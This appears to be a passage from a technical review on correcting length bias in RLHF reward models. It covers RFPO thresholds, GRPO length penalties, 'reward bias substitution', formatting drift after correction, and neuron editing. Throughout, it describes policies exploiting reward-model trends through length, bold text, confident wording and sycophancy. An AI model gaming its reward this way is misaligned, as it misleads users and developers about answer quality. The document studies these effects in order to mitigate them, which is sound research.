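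The threshold alone was not enough. With a threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy drifted down by 4 points. In an older run with neither a correction nor a threshold, answers became 73% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The threshold also did not stop all drift. At the start, the share of answers rewarded was within about a point of the share that were correct. After 300 steps, it was about 5 points higher than the share correct, so the policy had found more incorrect answers that passed. The critic still ranked answers as well as before, but the original threshold no longer suited the new answers. Using the checking program for a random half of the answers reduced the final gap to 1.3 points.

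After 300 steps, one RFPO policy averaged 41.1% on four sets of maths and science questions, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so neither method had added much. RFPO's main advantage was that each step took 28% less time because there was no critic to train during these steps, although training the critic beforehand had taken about 900 GPU-hours.

### Refitting for shorter answers

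A lower token limit changes which answers the critic sees, so Li and colleagues refitted the offsets and threshold when they reduced the limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens. They used 512 answers from the first step at the new limit, about half of them unfinished. The new offsets, based on six length groups, removed too little of the bias, leaving a gap of 0.049 between longer and shorter answers with the same outcome. Multiplying the offsets by 1.7 closed the gap.

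This multiplier does the same job as γ, but here its value came from the correctness labels. Anyone with such labels can run the same check before training and adjust the correction until long and short answers that are equally correct get similar scores.

Training with the refitted reward remained stable for 310 steps. Average length rose only slightly, from 3,313 tokens over the first ten steps to 3,462 over the last hundred, and the average reward stayed within about 1.4 points of the true success rate. With only one run of each setup, validation accuracy averaged 47.6% for the refitted reward, 46.6% for ordinary PPO at the same limit, and 48.3% for PPO at the original limit.

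A limit of 1,024 tokens was too low for the critic. Only 0.7% of answers finished, and 21% of the answers the critic scored above 0.5215 were correct. A policy trained on the uncorrected score at this limit improved from 5.5% to 19.3% on its training problems, while its accuracy with the full token budget fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

The researchers also simulated the lower limit by cutting longer answers to 1,024 tokens. The critic's positive verdicts on these shortened answers were correct 88% of the time. Answers of the same length can therefore behave very differently depending on how they were produced, so covering the right lengths is not enough reason to reuse a length curve.

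### What would change with a preference reward model

The threshold cannot be applied directly to chat. The critic learned from answers marked right or wrong, so a score near 1 means "probably correct" on any problem. A preference reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts, so a single threshold might accept every answer to one prompt and none to another. One alternative is to give a reward of 1 when an answer's calibrated score is higher than that of a reference response to the same prompt. This would also limit the gain from extra length, but it would ignore how much better one answer is than another, which matters more for an essay than for a maths result.

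Most chat prompts also lack correctness labels, so a developer could not separate justified from unjustified length effects in the same way. The specific numbers may not apply elsewhere, because all the RFPO experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model on maths. The critic also favoured short answers, whereas preference reward models have more often favoured long ones. But a policy that controls its answer length could exploit any length trend left in a continuous reward, whether the original bias favoured short or long answers.

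The published online runs with preference reward models use other corrections. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a reward model with two parts, one meant to absorb the length bias, and used the other for PPO. The PPO runs with ALBM also used a reward model trained to handle length. Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO with a fixed penalty per token. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tested only DPO and best-of-8 selection, citing PPO's computing requirements and sensitivity to its settings. Nobody appears to have published a GRPO run that refits the length curve within prompts as the policy changes.

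## Effects on other biases after length is removed

Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text than short ones, and more room for caveats. A reward model may raise or lower the score for each of these features, and subtracting a length curve leaves those effects in the score. A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may still raise it through formatting, confident wording or agreement with the user.

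Suppose a score is simply length plus formatting, r = x1 + x2, with both features measured in standard deviations from their average and a correlation of 0.5 between them. A line fitted to score against length alone has a slope of 1.5, because longer answers also have more formatting. Subtracting it leaves

r′ = x2 − 0.5 × x1.

The regression reduces the correlation between score and length from 0.87 to zero but leaves the correlation between score and formatting at 0.87. When two answers are the same length, an extra unit of formatting still adds a full point to the score. The policy now raises its score most by adding headings and bold text while cutting words.

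Length can also have unexpected links with other features. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A correction that favours short answers too strongly might therefore favour sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the facts. It might also discourage hedging, since hedges add length.

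### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward model was the Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward was

r − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiments used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds per value and 600 training steps per run. The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) to those with the largest penalty (λ = 8). TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

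| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Area under the ROC curve for confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one. The model therefore became more confident, but its stated confidence was less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Without the penalty, GRPO left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A test of sycophancy showed no significant change.

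Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that when a correction weakens one bias, optimisation shifts to features correlated with it. Their results leave some doubt about this mechanism, because TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4. The model may have become less accurate because it wrote less before answering, an effect that would matter little on a multiple-choice exam. Scoring the same answers with and without their hedges would show how much confident wording raises the reward model's scores.

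The penalty was also a fixed rate rather than a curve fitted to the scores, and it was probably much too steep. In the best-of-64 test, the within-prompt correlation between this reward model's scores and length was only 0.134. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the lengths. If lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a slope of 4 points per 100 tokens would require scores with a standard deviation of about 30 points, which seems implausible for answers to one prompt.

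The GRPO runs therefore show what can happen when training rewards brevity. An accurate length curve would not reward brevity, but a pooled curve is not always accurate. In the best-of-64 test, the pooled curve made this same reward model favour short answers on AlpacaEval, so training with a fitted correction could also reward brevity, though probably less strongly.

### What a fitted curve did to formatting

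Shinoda and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the fitted subtraction. They used RC-LWR to choose DPO training pairs for Gemma-2-9B-it, then counted several features in the trained model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The table shows the average count per answer.

| Training | Characters | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
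| GRM-Gemma2, raw scores | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM-Gemma2, RC-LWR | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2, penalty of 0.001 | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| FsfairX, raw scores | 1,612 | 0.24 | 18.6 |
| FsfairX, RC-LWR | 1,289 | 0.20 | 14.2 |
| FsfairX, penalty of 0.001 | 1,346 | 0.24 | 15.3 |

With GRM-Gemma2, the length correction shortened answers by 6% and raised the number of exclamation marks by 24%. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn questions, so the increase is just 10 to 20 exclamation marks in total, which is weak evidence that the bias shifted from length to exclamation marks. With FsfairX, the number of exclamation marks fell slightly.

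Training on GRM-Gemma2's raw scores raised the number of bold markers per 1,000 characters from 11.2 to 13.8. The rate was also 13.8 with RC-LWR, so the correction reduced the total number of bold markers only by making answers shorter.

The same pattern holds for FsfairX on the training pairs. Among pairs that differed in length, the longer answer was chosen 63% of the time with raw scores and 42% with RC-LWR. Among pairs that differed in bold text, the answer with more of it was chosen 67% of the time with raw scores and 61% with RC-LWR. RC-LWR overcorrected for length, so its scores favoured shorter answers, but they still favoured answers with more bold text.

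The RewardBench results did not predict the extra exclamation marks. On pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, GRM-Gemma2's accuracy was 85.6% both with and without RC-LWR. For FsfairX, the length correction seemed to reduce other biases. Its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.4% on those pairs and from 75.6% to 87.0% on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks.

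### The same correction with four starting policies

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any benchmark with a fixed set of responses. In their theorem, they compare a policy trained on the raw score with one trained on the corrected score. A correction succeeds if true quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. It overcorrects if quality falls and the other unwanted features stay the same. It shifts the bias if another unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve.

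Their example describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as length (y1), confidence (y2) and quality (y3). The true score is y3. The reward model's score is y1 + y2 + y3, so it wrongly rewards length and confidence. The correction subtracts y1 and leaves y2 + y3. In the benchmark responses, the three numbers are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution.

The starting policy's answers also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each feature, but here the features can be correlated. With normal distributions like these, training under a KL penalty of strength β moves the averages without changing the spread. A reward of one point per unit of length raises average length by 1/β, and it raises the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length reverses these effects:

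change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β

The table gives the results for four starting policies with β = 1.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but confidence has changed |
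| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and benchmark responses, so every benchmark result is the same, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each response. The outcome depends on how length relates to confidence and quality in the starting policy's answers, which the benchmark does not contain.

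"Shifted" here means any change in another unwanted feature, up or down. In the table, confidence falls because the policy had been raising it as a side effect of writing longer answers. If longer answers were less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by 0.5. The GRPO runs changed in the same direction. The reward for confidence stays at one point per unit throughout, so confidence can shift without the policy finding a new way to exploit the score.

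The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite some practical evidence, including an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also describe an exception. If the benchmark responses come from the starting policy, weighting each response by exp(score / β) gives an estimate of what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

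The responses used to fit the correction can also change the outcome. In another example, Lamparth and colleagues gave the reward model a curved length effect and fitted a linear coefficient for length. The coefficient was −1.4 when fitted on mostly short responses and +1.0 when fitted on responses centred on the average length. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first length term raised true quality by 0.14 and subtracting the second lowered it by 0.10. LOWESS should largely avoid this problem because it can fit the curve, provided the batch covers the lengths the policy produces.

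### Measuring what the trained policy writes

The matching positive result is that a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the raw score and another on the corrected score, then measuring how the averages of true quality and every other unwanted feature change between the two policies' answers. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these changes.

The result assumes that scores and features are bounded, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last condition can fail in practice, since a five-word answer can't contain many exclamation marks. Developers also need a complete list of unwanted features and a way to measure true quality. Nobody has such a measure for most chat prompts, so the GRPO experiment used TriviaQA accuracy as a substitute.

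A finding of no change applies only to the features tested. A policy could still have moved towards a feature that nobody measured, or become very confident on some questions and very hesitant on others without changing its average. Because measurements are noisy, Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. They do not adjust for the number of features tested, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer shifted biases.

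By this standard, none of the 30 published methods they surveyed has shown that it removes a bias cleanly:

- Five lowered true quality in at least one reported setting. These include the LOWESS subtraction and the removal of a length direction from the reward model's activations, both on the strength of the best-of-64 test.
- Twelve improved the answers of a trained or selected policy, but their papers did not report the other features needed to rule out a shifted bias.
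- The remaining 13 came without any measurement of how the correction changed the quality of a policy's answers.

No paper in the survey measured how confident a policy's answers were, so the published results cannot show whether the methods shifted the bias from length to confidence. Most of the methods may have worked as intended.

### Correcting formatting as well as length

One option is to correct several features together. The subtraction works for any feature that a program can count. Huang and colleagues tried it on markdown formatting by counting the headers, lists and bold strings in each RewardBench response, fitting the scores against this count and subtracting the fitted curve. Across the 33 reward models, the average gain was 1.86 points with RC-LWR and 1.81 with RC-Mean.

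They then fitted length and markdown jointly. LOWESS needs to know which responses are close to each other, so they converted both features to standard deviations from the mean and used the ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = √(difference in length² + difference in markdown²)

| Features corrected with RC-LWR | Average gain on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Markdown | 1.86 |
| Length and markdown | 2.58 |
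| Length | 2.93 |

Correcting for both length and markdown helped less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The two features may be correlated, which their method does not address, and the distance formula gives a standard deviation of each the same weight.

The first reason explains why the two gains are not additive, but not why the joint gain is smaller. Answers with more markdown are usually longer, so a markdown curve already removes part of the length effect, which probably accounts for some of the 1.86 points. But correlation alone should not make a joint fit worse, because multiple regression is designed to separate the effects of correlated features.

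Two other explanations seem plausible. Adding a second feature spreads the same 5,970 responses over a plane instead of a line, so local fits become noisier or average over less similar responses. Formatting may also be related to quality on RewardBench, in which case subtracting its whole trend removes useful information, just as subtracting the length trend does when longer answers are better. The difference is only 0.35 points, so it may not need either explanation.

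Huang and colleagues also measured only benchmark accuracy in this experiment. They did not train a policy on the jointly corrected scores, so it remains unknown whether the joint fit would have prevented the excess bold text that Shinoda and colleagues found after correcting length alone.

More features would make the local fit even harder. With five, few responses would be close to one another on all of them. A linear regression on all the features needs much less data, but it misses any nonlinear effects, and the result still depends on which features are included. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) criticizes earlier work in general because most methods handle one bias, which researchers have to identify in advance.

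### Editing neurons for five features

Shinoda and colleagues correct five features inside the reward model instead of in its scores. The features are length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap, which is the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. Their method does not require retraining:

1. Run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and record each neuron's activation after the last token, along with the five features of each response.
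2. For each feature, compute the rank correlation between every neuron's activation and the feature. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
3. When scoring a new response, replace the activations of all the selected neurons with their median values from step 1.

Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their medians, m*, is meant to estimate how the reward model would compare two answers if they did not differ in these features. The corrected margin is r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*). The rest of the network still processes each response normally. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the activations to zero and copying them from one response to the other, but medians worked best.

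They chose k separately for each feature by testing 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations on the same 500 examples. The search selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM-Gemma2 and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. Most of the neurons that correlated strongly with these features were in the early layers, which suggests that reward models detect such surface features before they process much of the meaning.

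RewardBench accuracy barely changed, rising from 89.0% to 89.1% for GRM-Gemma2 and from 86.7% to 86.8% for FsfairX. Both models became slightly less accurate on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, even though paragraph breaks were one of the corrected features. The researchers suspect that the edits for different features interfere with one another.

Training showed larger differences. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates after DPO, with the length-controlled rate first and the ordinary rate second.

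| Language model and reward model | Raw scores | RC-LWR | Neuron editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM-Gemma2 | 37.5% / 47.5% | 39.8% / 47.6% | 41.9% / 50.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8% / 49.7% | 43.1% / 47.1% | 39.5% / 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM-Gemma2 | 58.8% / 57.2% | 59.9% / 55.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3% / 58.6% | 60.6% / 51.3% | 57.8% / 60.5% |

RC-LWR had the higher length-controlled win rate in three of the four cases, while neuron editing had the higher ordinary win rate in all four. This is partly because the ordinary win rate favours long answers, and neuron editing left answers about as long as training on raw scores did. With Gemma and GRM-Gemma2, neuron editing slightly lowered the ordinary win rate and the MT-Bench rating (from 8.01 to 7.89), although Shinoda and colleagues describe the method as free of trade-offs.

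These runs also partially replicate the DPO experiments by Huang and colleagues. RC-LWR raised the length-controlled win rate in every run, but by 1 to 5 points instead of the original 7 to 10. One of the two reward models and the training settings for Llama differed from the original experiments.

Unlike the length corrections, neuron editing did not increase the number of exclamation marks. With GRM-Gemma2, Gemma's answers averaged 0.49 exclamation marks, compared with 0.50 after training on raw scores. But the answers still averaged 1,511 characters, and the number of bold markers fell only from 21.2 to 20.1. With FsfairX, all the features stayed almost the same. The method may have avoided side effects largely because it changed little.

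To see whether all five features mattered, the researchers trained Llama again with FsfairX, leaving out one feature at a time. Leaving out the edits for either exclamation marks or length lowered the length-controlled win rate from 39.5% to 37.1%, while leaving out those for overlap raised it to 40.0%. With one result per setting, these differences could be noise, but they give some reason to consider features other than length.

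The method cannot correct a feature that the researchers did not specify, except by accident. For example, Gemma used fewer lists after training with the edited reward model, although lists were not among the five features. The method also needs the reward model's activations, as does removing a length direction.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reduced a reward model's sensitivity to both length and sycophancy by training the model to separate the causes of quality from other features.
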